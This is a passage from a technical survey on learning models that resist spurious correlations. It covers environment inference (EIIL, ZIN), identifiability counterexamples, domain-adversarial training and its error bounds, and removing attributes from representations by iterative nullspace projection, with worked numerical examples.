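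"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" tested how much EIIL depends on its reference model by varying the share of flipped labels in the colored digits. With more than 20% flipped, color predicts the training labels better than shape does, so the reference model learns color, and EIIL does at least as well as IRM. With less than 10% flipped, shape is the better predictor. Ordinary training then learns shape and does well, but EIIL uses that model as its reference, splits the data so that shape looks unreliable, and fails. Replacing the reference with a hand-written rule that used only color made the method work at every noise level, but this required knowing that color was the feature to remove.

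### One dataset, two possible core features

A better way of inferring environments would not solve this problem. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this with an example that has only a binary label and two binary features, which correspond to shape and color in the digits. Half of the data come from each of two environments, and the data could have arisen in two ways.

In process A, shape is the core feature. The label matches the shape with probability 0.75 in both environments. The color then depends on the label, matching it with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2, an average of 0.85.

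In process B, color is the core feature. The label matches the color with probability 0.85 in both environments. The shape follows the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2, an average of 0.75.

Each environment's entries in the table are products of two of these probabilities. In environment 1 of process A, for instance, both features match the label with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.600. The last column is the average of the two environments and is the same for both processes.

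| What matches the label | A, env. 1 | A, env. 2 | B, env. 1 | B, env. 2 | Mixed data, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and color | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Color only | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

Even unlimited mixed data cannot distinguish process A from process B, because every statistic computed from inputs and labels has the same value under both. Anyone who knows the environments can tell them apart, because shape is the stable feature in A and color is the stable feature in B.

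Inferring environments doesn't help, because which feature looks stable depends on how the images are split. If they are split by whether color matches the label, shape matches the label in 75% of the images in each group (0.6375/0.85 and 0.1125/0.15), so shape looks perfectly stable. If they are split by whether shape matches the label, color matches the label in 85% of the images in each group (0.6375/0.75 and 0.2125/0.25), so color looks perfectly stable.

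Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the example to any data mixed from several environments in which the spurious features are related to the label. For any such data, another process generates exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels but has a different set of core features, including some that were spurious in the original process. So no algorithm that receives only inputs and labels can find the core features in every case. A method that succeeds relies on an added assumption, such as that an ordinary model learns the spurious feature first, and Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state these assumptions.

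### The experiment with colored digits

Lin and colleagues then built both datasets. The first follows process A and is the colored-digit task of Arjovsky and colleagues. The second follows process B, so color is the core feature and shape is the spurious one. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The top row of the table gives the results for a model they trained on the core feature alone.

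| Method | Given the true environments? | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, color is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL's training accuracy was similar on both datasets, at 72.5% and 74.0%, as one would expect if it treats the same data in the same way. Each time it removed color and relied on shape, which was right for one dataset but badly wrong for the other.

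When color is the core feature, EIIL erases real signal. Color would have given 85% accuracy on the test set, and ordinary training got most of the way there without any correction. With EIIL, accuracy fell to 17.8%. Losing the color signal explains the drop as far as 50%, which a model with no other feature to use would score by guessing. The rest of the drop comes from relying on shape, which usually indicates the wrong label in the test set.

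Learning from Failure tended to rely on color in both cases and did somewhat worse than ordinary training when color was the core feature. It did poorly in the first case but succeeded on the digits that Nam and colleagues used, where shape completely determines the label. Here the shape suggests the wrong label for a quarter of the images, so images that a color-based model gets wrong often have misleading shapes too. Only IRM did well on both datasets, and it was also the only method given information that differed between them.

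### The same result for graphs

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar limit for graphs, which are sets of nodes and links such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each artificial graph in the paper joins a core piece to a spurious piece. In one example, the core piece matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, while the spurious piece matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Both match it 80% of the time in the mixed data, so swapping their roles would leave that data unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove that any learning algorithm must fail on either the original or the swapped version.

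They also examine methods that create new training graphs instead of inferring environments. These methods cut out the piece a model identifies as the core, join it to the rest of another graph, and keep the first graph's label. Suppose the core matches the label in 75% of the original graphs and the spurious piece in 85%. If the model mistakes the spurious piece for the core, the true core matches the label in only 50% of the new graphs, no better than chance, while the spurious piece still matches in 85%. Training on the new graphs then leads the model to ignore the core.

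Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to rule out the ambiguous cases. The environments must vary the link between every spurious piece and the label, and one kind of piece must be more strongly related to the label than the other in all environments. They say that the second assumption resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but the numbers in that example satisfy it under both processes. Color is the stronger predictor in both environments, whether the data come from process A (0.8 and 0.9 against 0.75) or process B (0.85 against 0.8 and 0.7). One still has to know whether the stronger predictor is the spurious one. The method of Chen and colleagues gets that knowledge from an assistant model, which must be sensitive to changes of environment. They sort the graphs by whether the assistant predicts their labels correctly, and keep the piece that graphs with the same label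 share across the two sets.

### What true environment labels can and cannot settle

Recorded environments resolve the ambiguity in the counterexample, but they don't always identify the core features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives two small cases in which two environments leave two candidates, either one feature alone or that feature with a second. A third environment rules out the pair in the first case and the single feature in the second. A researcher who had only two environments and always preferred the smaller set would have been right in the first case but would have discarded a useful feature in the second.

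*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) addresses the general problem. If the label arises in the same way in every environment, its direct causes form a stable set, and adding any feature that is not an effect of the label keeps the set stable. Without further assumptions about the environments, some stable sets omit a cause and others include an effect. A method that chooses a set that omits a cause loses real signal, even though the set passes the invariance test.

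More environments help only if the spurious features behave differently across them. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, increasing this difference raised the share of core features found from 20% to 100%. They recommend checking how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments before blaming the training method. They also construct cases in which the data are enough to identify the core features, but finding them takes an exhaustive search. Any fast algorithm for these cases would also solve another search problem that they assume is hard.

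IRM can erase useful features even when the environments are correct and plentiful, as Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, show. In their example,

y = x₁ + c · x₂ + noise

where c is +1 in some environments and −1 in others. Both features cause y, but the effect of x₂ changes direction, as the connotation of a word may change from one community to another. IRM keeps only x₁. If x₁, x₂ and the noise all have variance σ², this leaves a mean squared error of 2σ², when a model that knew the sign of c could reach σ². Choraria and colleagues suggest grouping the environments that share a value of c and training for invariance within each group. The model then retains x₂ and can still drop a third feature that is only an effect of y. Someone has to know which environments belong together, and to which group a new one belongs.

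### Using time, place or other side information

Lin and colleagues' own remedy, ZIN, needs less than a full record of environments. It uses an auxiliary variable Z, such as the date or location of each example, and learns a function ρ that assigns examples to a small number of environments on the basis of Z alone. For a given split, the penalty on a representation is

Σ over k of [ loss of the shared classifier in environment k − loss of a classifier fitted to environment k ]

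A large difference means that the best classifier differs between environments. Training picks the split that makes the penalty as large as possible and the representation that keeps the sum of the loss and the penalty small.

In their analysis, the method finds the core features if Z satisfies two conditions, written here with H for the uncertainty that remains about the label:

H(Y | core features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | core features), for every split ρ

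H(Y | s, ρ(Z)) < H(Y | s), for each spurious feature s and at least one split ρ

ZIN depends on two conditions. First, splitting the data based on Z must never make the core features look unstable, or ZIN will discard core features. Second, Z must contain enough information to expose every spurious feature, or ZIN will keep some of them.

EIIL violates the first condition because its split can depend on the label. With the colored digits, one could put every image whose shape matches the label into one environment and the rest into the other. The shape alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label, but the shape and the environment together determine it, so even a core feature would appear unstable. A date cannot have this effect unless it provides information about the label that the core features don't.

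In a simulation, a spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second, while the core feature matched it 90% of the time throughout. The worst accuracy over four test sets was 57.3% for ordinary training, 16.8% for EIIL and 85.4% for ZIN with time as Z. IRM reached 85.5% when given the half each example came from.

On the celebrity faces, this time with smiling as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, the worst accuracy rose from 47.6% with one auxiliary annotation to 67.3% with seven, which included age, glasses and high cheekbones but not gender. Smiling can raise the cheeks, so the cheekbone annotation may well contain information about the label, which would break the first condition.

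A third test shows that a poor choice of Z can lower accuracy. Models learned to identify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and were tested on data from Africa. With latitude and longitude as Z, ZIN reached 66.1%, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training and 64.8% for EIIL. With climate as Z, it reached only 62.5%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to climate itself helping to predict what grows in a place. On new data from the training regions, ZIN with location scored 72.2% and ordinary training 75.9%, so some of the signal ZIN discarded was useful there.

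Choosing Z requires knowing how the data arose. Lin and colleagues advise against using any variable that is a direct cause or an effect of the label, and Chen and colleagues point out that this condition cannot be verified from the data alone. Side information can also fail to separate the data into environments that differ. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, note that bird photographs from Spain and Portugal may show the same mixture of species and backgrounds. Grouping them by country would then reveal no change in the link between bird and background, though including photographs from Iceland might reveal one.

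### Changing the feature on purpose

An intervention can distinguish the two processes more directly than passive records can. Repainting a digit would change its label in process B but not in process A. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) describes environments as natural experiments, with one base environment as the control group and the others as treatment groups. Under its assumptions, which include that there are no causal cycles, two environments besides the base one are enough to recover which variables cause which.

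With images, a person can judge the result of an artificial intervention. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a human teacher sees an original image beside an altered version and decides whether to add the altered one to the training data. The experiments also include a teacher that decides at random, to check that any improvement comes from the judgment and not just from having more images. In most of the experiments, however, the teacher is another network, trained on data without the spurious correlation.

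### Training several predictors and choosing one

A different approach is to learn several predictors that all fit the training data and choose between them later. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, motivate it with chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already have a thin drain in the chest as treatment, so both the drain and the lung predict the diagnosis. A model that has learned the drain will fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

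The DivDis method needs labeled training data and a set of unlabeled examples from the setting where the model will be used. It trains a single network with several output heads, each of which must predict the training labels well. On the unlabeled examples, training also minimizes the mutual information between the heads' predictions, so that one head's answer gives little information about another's. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a head could always give the opposite of another head's answer while using the same feature. Another loss term keeps each head from giving every example the same label.

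A person then labels the few examples on which the heads differ most, and the head with the highest accuracy on them becomes the final model. Labeling a random sample also works but takes more labels. The person can also pick a head without labeling anything, by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head uses. On images that joined a digit to a picture of a car or truck, one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, so someone who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose at a glance.

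Lee and colleagues tested DivDis severely by removing all the exceptions from the Waterbirds training set, so that the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy. Choosing between two independently trained networks in the same way gave 36.0%, because both had learned similar features. On this task and a similar one with celebrity faces, DivDis did better with four labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

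DivDis's results are weaker on the standard celebrity faces, whose training set does contain exceptions. When group labels guided the choice of settings for both methods, DivDis reached 55.0% and JTT reached 81.1%, although JTT fell to 40.6% without the labels. DivDis can also choose only among the heads it has, so if every head has learned a mixture of core and spurious features, even the best one will rely on both.

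Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, apply a similar idea to models that adapt to unlabeled data during use. They ran an existing adaptation method five times with different random seeds. The quantity it minimizes was almost the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Their system maintains several diverse versions of the model and combines their predictions, which typically gains 1 to 4 points. It does not use labels to check which version is right, so a spurious feature that most versions share can still affect the combined prediction.

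Choosing between the heads requires labels from the setting where the model will be used. Suppose one head has learned shape and another color, and they disagree about an image. In the mixed data of the counterexample, color is right in 65% of such cases (0.2125 out of 0.325) under both processes, so no number of labels from that data would identify the right head. In Lin and colleagues' test sets, the core feature is right in 96% of the disagreements if it is shape and 98% if it is color, so a single label for one of those images would nearly always identify the right head.

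The choice of which examples the person labels also matters. A common choice is the examples the model is least certain about. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues show why this fails when the model relies on a spurious feature. A model that has learned to use the background confidently classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, so this method never selects the image that would correct it. They instead average the uncertainty over all images from the same source, such as a region or a camera, and request labels for images from the sources with the highest averages.

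## Training until an adversary cannot tell domains or groups apart

Invariant risk minimization requires the best prediction from a representation to be the same in every environment, while domain-adversarial training requires that the representation not reveal which environment an input came from. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) introduced domain-adversarial training in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* for cases where developers have labeled examples from one domain (the source), such as film reviews, but only unlabeled examples from the domain where they will use the model (the target), such as book reviews.

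The designers label the domains but not the features, and training pushes the model to discard whatever predicts the domain, useful or not.

### Encoder, classifier and adversary

The method trains three networks together. An encoder turns each input into a representation z, a task classifier predicts the label from z, and an adversary predicts the domain from z. The objective is

E = L_task − λ · L_domain

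where L_task is the classifier's average loss on the labeled source examples, L_domain is the adversary's average loss on the source plus its average loss on the target, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Training adjusts the encoder and the task classifier to minimize E, and the adversary to maximize it. The adversary therefore gets better at predicting the domain while the encoder makes that prediction harder.

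At each step, the classifier and the adversary each change their parameters to reduce their own loss. The encoder's parameters θ change by

−μ ( ∂L_task/∂θ − λ · ∂L_domain/∂θ )

where μ is the step size. Because of the minus sign before λ, the encoder moves toward a lower loss for the classifier and a higher loss for the adversary. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a simple way to do this, called a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary. It leaves the representation unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so standard training software can update all three networks at once.

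The justification is a bound from earlier theory. Leaving aside terms for sample size,

target error ≤ source error + divergence between the domains + β

The divergence measures how well a classifier can separate the two domains, and β is the combined error of the best single classifier on both. Adversarial training reduces the first two terms, but its objective does not control β, which depends on the representation and can grow as the encoder discards information.

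The method works well when the features that reveal the domain are irrelevant to the task. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) reviews results for a standard test in which the source is plain handwritten digits and the target is digits laid over photographs. In earlier work, accuracy on the target was above 55% with source data alone, above 80% with unlabeled target images added, and above 95% with target labels. The photographs reveal the domain but are unrelated to the digit, so a model can discard information about them and still recognize the digit.

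### When the label itself reveals the domain

Suppose that 50% of the source examples and 90% of the target examples are positive. Even a representation that contained only the correct label would help the adversary. If the domains were the same size, the adversary would be right 70% of the time by predicting "target" for every positive and "source" for every negative. To reduce that accuracy to 50%, the encoder has to discard some of the information about the label.

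The minimum damage follows from counting. If the representation is fully invariant, z has the same distribution in both domains, so any classifier that uses only z makes positive predictions at the same rate q in both. A classifier's error rate is at least the gap between its rate of positive predictions and the true rate of positives. Therefore

source error ≥ |q − 0.5| and target error ≥ |q − 0.9|

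source error + target error ≥ 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

If the classifier makes no errors on the source, q is 0.5 and at least 40% of its target predictions are wrong. Labeling every target example positive would give an error rate of 10%.

The minimum error is lower when invariance is only partial. If the best possible adversary identifies the domain correctly with probability a, and the domains are of equal size, the rates of positive predictions can differ by up to 2a − 1, so the two domains' error rates sum to at least 0.4 − (2a − 1). This minimum is 0.2 at a = 0.6 and zero at a = 0.7, the accuracy an adversary could reach from the label alone.

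The loss can also exceed the minimum. Suppose that positives look the same in both domains, negatives do too, and only their frequencies differ, a situation known as label shift. Full invariance then requires

0.5 · P(z | positive) + 0.5 · P(z | negative) = 0.9 · P(z | positive) + 0.1 · P(z | negative)

for every z, which is possible only if P(z | positive) = P(z | negative). The representation then contains no information about the label. The best remaining strategy is to call everything positive, with errors of 50% and 10%. A classifier that was perfect on the source would have been perfect on the target without any correction, so here full invariance erases all the signal and gains nothing.

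### The information-theoretic bound

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a related limit:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)², if d_Y ≥ d_Z

Here d_Y is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two domains' label distributions, and d_Z is the same distance between their representation distributions. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Its square is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0.147 for label rates of 50% and 90%. With full invariance d_Z is 0, so the bound is half of 0.147, or about 0.07.

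This bound is much weaker than the 0.4 from the counting argument. For two classes and full invariance, the counting argument always gives a bound at least twice as large, because the divergence never exceeds the difference between the two rates. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest, but it uses the quantity that adversarial training reduces when the adversary is ideal, which connects the training objective directly to the errors.

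They also trained the original method on four transfers between digit image datasets with different label frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined. Accuracy on the source training data kept improving during the decline, so a developer without target labels would not notice it.

### Merging inputs that need different answers

Invariance can be unsafe even when label frequencies are equal across domains. In a counterexample by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are labeled positive. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are labeled positive. Half of each domain is positive, and the rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every input correctly.

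If the encoder adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no adversary can separate them. But the source input −0.75, labelled negative, and the target input 1.25, labelled positive, both become 0.25. Any prediction at 0.25 is therefore wrong in one of the domains. The same holds at every other point, so the two error rates sum to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on the entire target. Both of the earlier bounds are zero here because they depend only on label frequencies.

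Johansson and colleagues trace such failures to encoders that are not invertible, which can give different inputs the same representation. Their bound on the target error includes a term for information that the encoder discards and that matters more in the target than in the source. This term is zero if the encoder is invertible, but otherwise calculating it requires target labels.

Their example corresponds to an extreme version of Waterbirds. Suppose every source bird appears against its usual background and every target bird against the opposite one, with equal numbers of each kind of bird in both domains. Neither the bird nor the background alone reveals the domain, but the combination does. The encoder can therefore defeat the adversary by keeping only one of them. Either choice gives perfect accuracy on the source and the same value of the objective, but keeping the bird gives no errors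 on the target, while keeping the background makes every target prediction wrong.

In these examples the representation still determines the target label, but the relationship is reversed from the source. A classifier retrained on target labels would recover it. Johansson and colleagues tested this on real digits by removing more and more digit classes from the target while leaving the source unchanged. The adversarial model did steadily worse on the target as the label frequencies diverged. When they kept its encoder fixed and retrained only the classifier on target labels, accuracy was almost as high as with full training on those labels. The encoder had kept most of the label information, but the classifier trained on the source did not map it correctly to target labels.

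They suggest a reconstruction loss, which penalizes an encoder if a second network cannot rebuild the input from the encoder's output. *LFreeDA* (2025), a system for keeping Windows malware detection up to date, combines such a loss with a domain adversary. The two conflict if applied to the same representation, because a representation with enough information to rebuild the whole input would also reveal its domain.

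### How much label information invariance costs

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculate the cost exactly for binary labels and two domains or groups. Write A for the domain or group, and assume that the input determines both A and the label Y. The most label information that a fully invariant representation can retain is

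max I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − Δ · H(A), with Δ = | P(Y = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | A = 1) |

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. In the running example with domains of equal size, H(Y) is 0.88 bits, Δ is 0.4 and H(A) is 1 bit. Full invariance therefore costs at least 0.4 bits and leaves at most 0.48.

An encoder can reach this limit by sorting each domain's examples into three bins. The first holds 50% of the examples, all positive. The second holds 40%, which are negative in the source and positive in the target. The third holds the remaining 10%, all negative. Each bin is the same size in both domains, so knowing an example's bin doesn't help identify its domain. The middle bin merges inputs that need different answers, as even the best invariant encoder must, so any answer for it is wrong for one domain and the total error is exactly 0.4.

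The loss also depends on the sizes of the domains. If one domain made up only 5% of the data, H(A) would be 0.29 bits and the loss 0.11 bits, because the errors can fall mainly on the smaller domain. This small average loss could still be a large one for the people in a minority group.

At the other extreme, a representation that retains all the label information must reveal at least I(A; Y) about the domain, which is 0.147 bits in the example. Allowing this small leak saves 0.4 bits about the label. Zhao, Dan and colleagues use the two extremes to identify representations that lose more than they need to. A representation is certainly suboptimal if

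I(A; Z) / I(A; Y) + H(Y | Z) / (Δ · H(A)) > 1

An encoder that revealed 0.10 bits about the domain and lost 0.30 bits about the label would score 0.68 + 0.75 = 1.43, so a better encoder could reduce either figure without increasing the other.

A model can score high on invariance just by discarding information. *Integrating single-cell RNA-seq datasets with substantial batch effects* shows this for a method that merges gene-activity data from different experiments without using an adversary. Strengthening the method's penalty mixed the experiments better but preserved less of the biology, partly because the penalty pushed some dimensions of the representation close to zero in every cell.

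If Δ is zero, full invariance need not remove any label information. In *Representation via Representations*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020) study such a case, where labeled data come from many domains, such as hospitals, and one signal predicts the label well in all of them. They treat the domain as a sensitive attribute that the representation should hide, and prove conditions under which a model performs well on new domains, provided these are not too different from the training domains. Their theory and experiments support collecting data from more domains.

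### Matching within each class

One reply to the lower bounds is to compare like with like. Instead of requiring the same overall distribution of z in both domains, a method can require

P(z | Y = y, source) = P(z | Y = y, target), for every label y

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) call this condition generalized label shift in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. A representation that encodes the correct label and nothing else satisfies it regardless of the label frequencies in each domain, so the condition does not force errors. If it holds, the classifier's source and target errors sum to at most twice its error rate on the source class where it does worst.

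The target has no labels, so a method cannot match the classes directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead weight each source example by how much more common its class is in the target:

w_y = P(Y = y in the target) / P(Y = y in the source)

In the running example, positives have weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and negatives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted source is then 90% positive, like the target, so the adversary cannot use label frequencies to tell the two domains apart.

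They estimate the weights from the classifier's mistakes. Suppose it gets 80% of each class right on the source and calls 74% of the target positive. Splitting the source examples by prediction and true label gives two equations:

0.40 · w_pos + 0.10 · w_neg = 0.74

0.10 · w_pos + 0.40 · w_neg = 0.26

The solution is w_pos = 1.8 and w_neg = 0.2, which gives the correct estimate that 90% of the target is positive, even though the classifier labeled only 74% of it positive. In practice, the method updates the weights after each pass through the data.

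The method helped most where label frequencies differed most. On transfers between two digit collections, adversarial training reached 93.2% accuracy without weights and 94.9% with them. When Tachet des Combes and colleagues discarded 70% of the source examples in half of the classes, accuracy without weights fell to 83.2%, and the weights added 9.3 points. On images of household and office objects with the same change, accuracy was 51.3% without adaptation, 51.8% with an unweighted adversary, 57.6% with estimated weights and 60.9% with the true ones. These figures use each run's best test accuracy, which a developer could not identify without target labels. This choice favors the unweighted adversary, because its accuracy declines late in training.

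The reweighting depends on assumptions that unlabeled target data cannot confirm. If the classifier recognizes only 60% of target positives instead of 80%, it labels 56% of the target positive, and the equations give weights of 1.2 and 0.8. The method would then estimate that 60% of the target is positive instead of 90%, and the adversary would push the representation toward the wrong class balance. The equations also have no unique solution if the classifier's predictions do not distinguish the classes.

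Even with correct weights, matching the weighted source to the target guarantees a match within each class only under further conditions, such as each class occupying its own region of the representation, with that region the same in both domains. The two-interval counterexample violates this condition. Its classes are equally common, so the correct weights are all 1 and change nothing. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also prove that once the source error is zero and the weighted distributions match, the estimate returns whatever weights produced the match, even if they are wrong. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) warns that learning the representation and the weights together may not identify the true solution.

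*RLSbench* (2023), an independent comparison, found that popular adaptation methods did worse than training on the source alone when label frequencies differed severely between source and target. Methods designed for such differences, including a reweighted adversarial one, often failed to beat source-only training too. Existing methods did beat it when combined with two simpler steps. The first balances the classes during training, using predicted labels for the target data, and the second adjusts the final classifier to the estimated target label frequencies.

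### Uses and results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use gradient reversal when the source data are artificial. *A Multimodal Domain-Adversarial Network for Fragmentation Background Suppression* (2026) describes a classifier for AMS, a particle detector in space. The classifier learns to separate signal from background in simulated events, while an adversary learns to separate simulated events from flight data. This is meant to remove the simulation's flaws and keep the physics, but if signal is more common in the simulation than in flight, the signal itself helps the adversary tell the two domains apart.

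*Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026) avoids this problem through its choice of domains. The adversary distinguishes original scans from altered versions, and each training batch contains both versions of the same image slice. Both domains therefore contain the same anatomy, and the adversary can tell them apart only by the effects of the alteration. The weight λ follows a schedule from Ganin and colleagues, 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the share of training completed. λ rises from 0 to 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through.

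Adversarial training often does not achieve full invariance. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions became less correlated with the attributes during training, but a classifier trained afterwards could still recover the attributes. An adversary's failure to predict an attribute is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone, particularly since the adversary may itself rely on the wrong features.

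In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of matching on text from different sources, such as clinical notes from several sites. In the training data, about 20% of the examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive, and the test data reversed these proportions. The formula of Zhao, Dan and colleagues implies that hiding the source completely would remove 0.6 bits of the 1 bit of label information in such training data.

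| Method | Drug abuse in notes | Death in hospital records | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Adversary on the whole representation | 85% | 36% | 52% | 57% |
| Adversary within each class | 87% | 37% | 45% | 56% |
| Discarding examples to balance the sources | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies on the reversed test data. Neither adversary improved the average. Discarding examples until the label was equally common in both sources did better, although it gave the model less data. Discarding them also makes Δ zero in the training set, so the source no longer helps predict the label and the model gains less from learning to identify the source.

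Tan and colleagues add that matching within classes is not always the right goal. Suppose an unrecorded factor influences both the label and the source. If the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, predictions should be independent of the source within each class. If the features determine the label, as the words of a comment determine whether it is hateful, predictions should be independent of the source overall. Designers cannot tell which case applies from domain labels alone, so they have to know how the labels arose.

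## Deleting the directions that a probe finds

Projection methods edit a network's representation after training, whereas adversarial training shapes it during training. The designers label each training example with the value of an attribute, such as gender. The method uses these labels to infer which directions in the representation encode the attribute, and deletes them. Fein and colleagues correct for length in reward models in the same way.

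The best-known version is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It first trains a probe, here a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation h. The probe's weight vector w, scaled to length 1, is the direction in which the probe looks for the attribute. The method replaces every h with

h − (w · h) w

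where w · h measures how far h extends along w. The probe now gives the same output for every input. Other directions may still reveal the attribute, so the method trains a new probe on the edited representations, deletes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that gender in word vectors is spread over many directions. After 35 rounds of deletion, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Deleting just ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions defined by word pairs such as "he" and "she" left it at 80.7%. But a small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds, so the method protects only against linear classifiers.

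### A correct probe and a slanted one

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, p and g, whose signs give a person's profession and gender. A profession classifier that uses only the sign of p gets all six people in the table right.

A correct gender probe has w = (0, 1), and deleting that direction sets g to zero and leaves p unchanged. A probe with w = (0.71, 0.71) also classifies everyone's gender correctly, but it gives weight to profession too. Deleting its direction turns (p, g) into ((p − g)/2, (g − p)/2).

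| Original (p, g) | After the correct probe | After the slanted probe |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, 3) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 2) |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (1, −3) | (1, 0) | (2, −2) |

Deleting the slanted probe's direction moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the same point, so no classifier can tell their professions apart. The profession coordinates of (1, 2) and (−1, −2) now have the wrong sign. The classifier is still right only about the two people whose profession is unusual for their gender. Any answer it gives now follows gender, although the original classifier ignored gender.

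The six points now lie on a single line, and their positions on it still give some indication of gender. In another round, a new probe would find that line, and deleting it would move all six points to (0, 0).

Even with the correct probe, the method is safe only if it stops after deleting the direction that probe finds. Two out of three people of each gender share a profession, so profession alone predicts gender better than guessing does. The next probe would therefore find the profession coordinate, and the method would delete it. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest training the probe in each round on examples from a single task class. This helps here because everyone in that class has the same p, so the probe can use only g. In a real network, however, the evidence for a profession varies within the class and may still correlate with gender.

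### Why probes slant

A probe can use task features even when the attribute's own features are strong enough. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows this for a case that assumes the best conditions for a probe, in which the attribute and the task have separate coordinates and the attribute's coordinates alone predict it perfectly. The probe can still use task features because of how training chooses among perfect classifiers.

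Their analysis assumes training that maximizes the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains long enough. In the table, the correct probe has a margin of 1, because the nearest people have g = 1 or g = −1. The slanted probe has a margin of 1.41, because profession moves those people further from the boundary. Profession points the wrong way for (−1, 3), but that person is far enough from the boundary that the slant doesn't reduce the margin. The task features therefore need to agree with the attribute only for the few examples nearest the boundary.

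Kumar and colleagues then prove that when INLP deletes the direction of such a probe, the first round mixes the attribute with the task features or, if the probe used only task features, damages those features and leaves the attribute intact. Later rounds cannot undo this. Deleting each new direction also shrinks the representation, so enough rounds can reduce it to zero.

Their theorem on adversarial removal concerns a linear layer trained on top of a fixed representation. Some layers that keep part of the attribute leave the adversary exactly as accurate as a layer that removes all of it. These layers also give the task classifier a larger margin, because the attribute helps with the examples nearest the boundary. Under further assumptions about those examples, such a layer does better on the combined training objective than one that removes the attribute completely. The classifier can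 therefore still use the attribute even when the adversary can only guess.

### Starting from a classifier that ignores the attribute

Real networks may not satisfy these assumptions, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the attribute, which gave it no reason to use the attribute. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP, using data in which the label and the attribute agreed in 50% (no correlation) to 99% of examples. If INLP removed only the attribute, the classifier's accuracy would not change.

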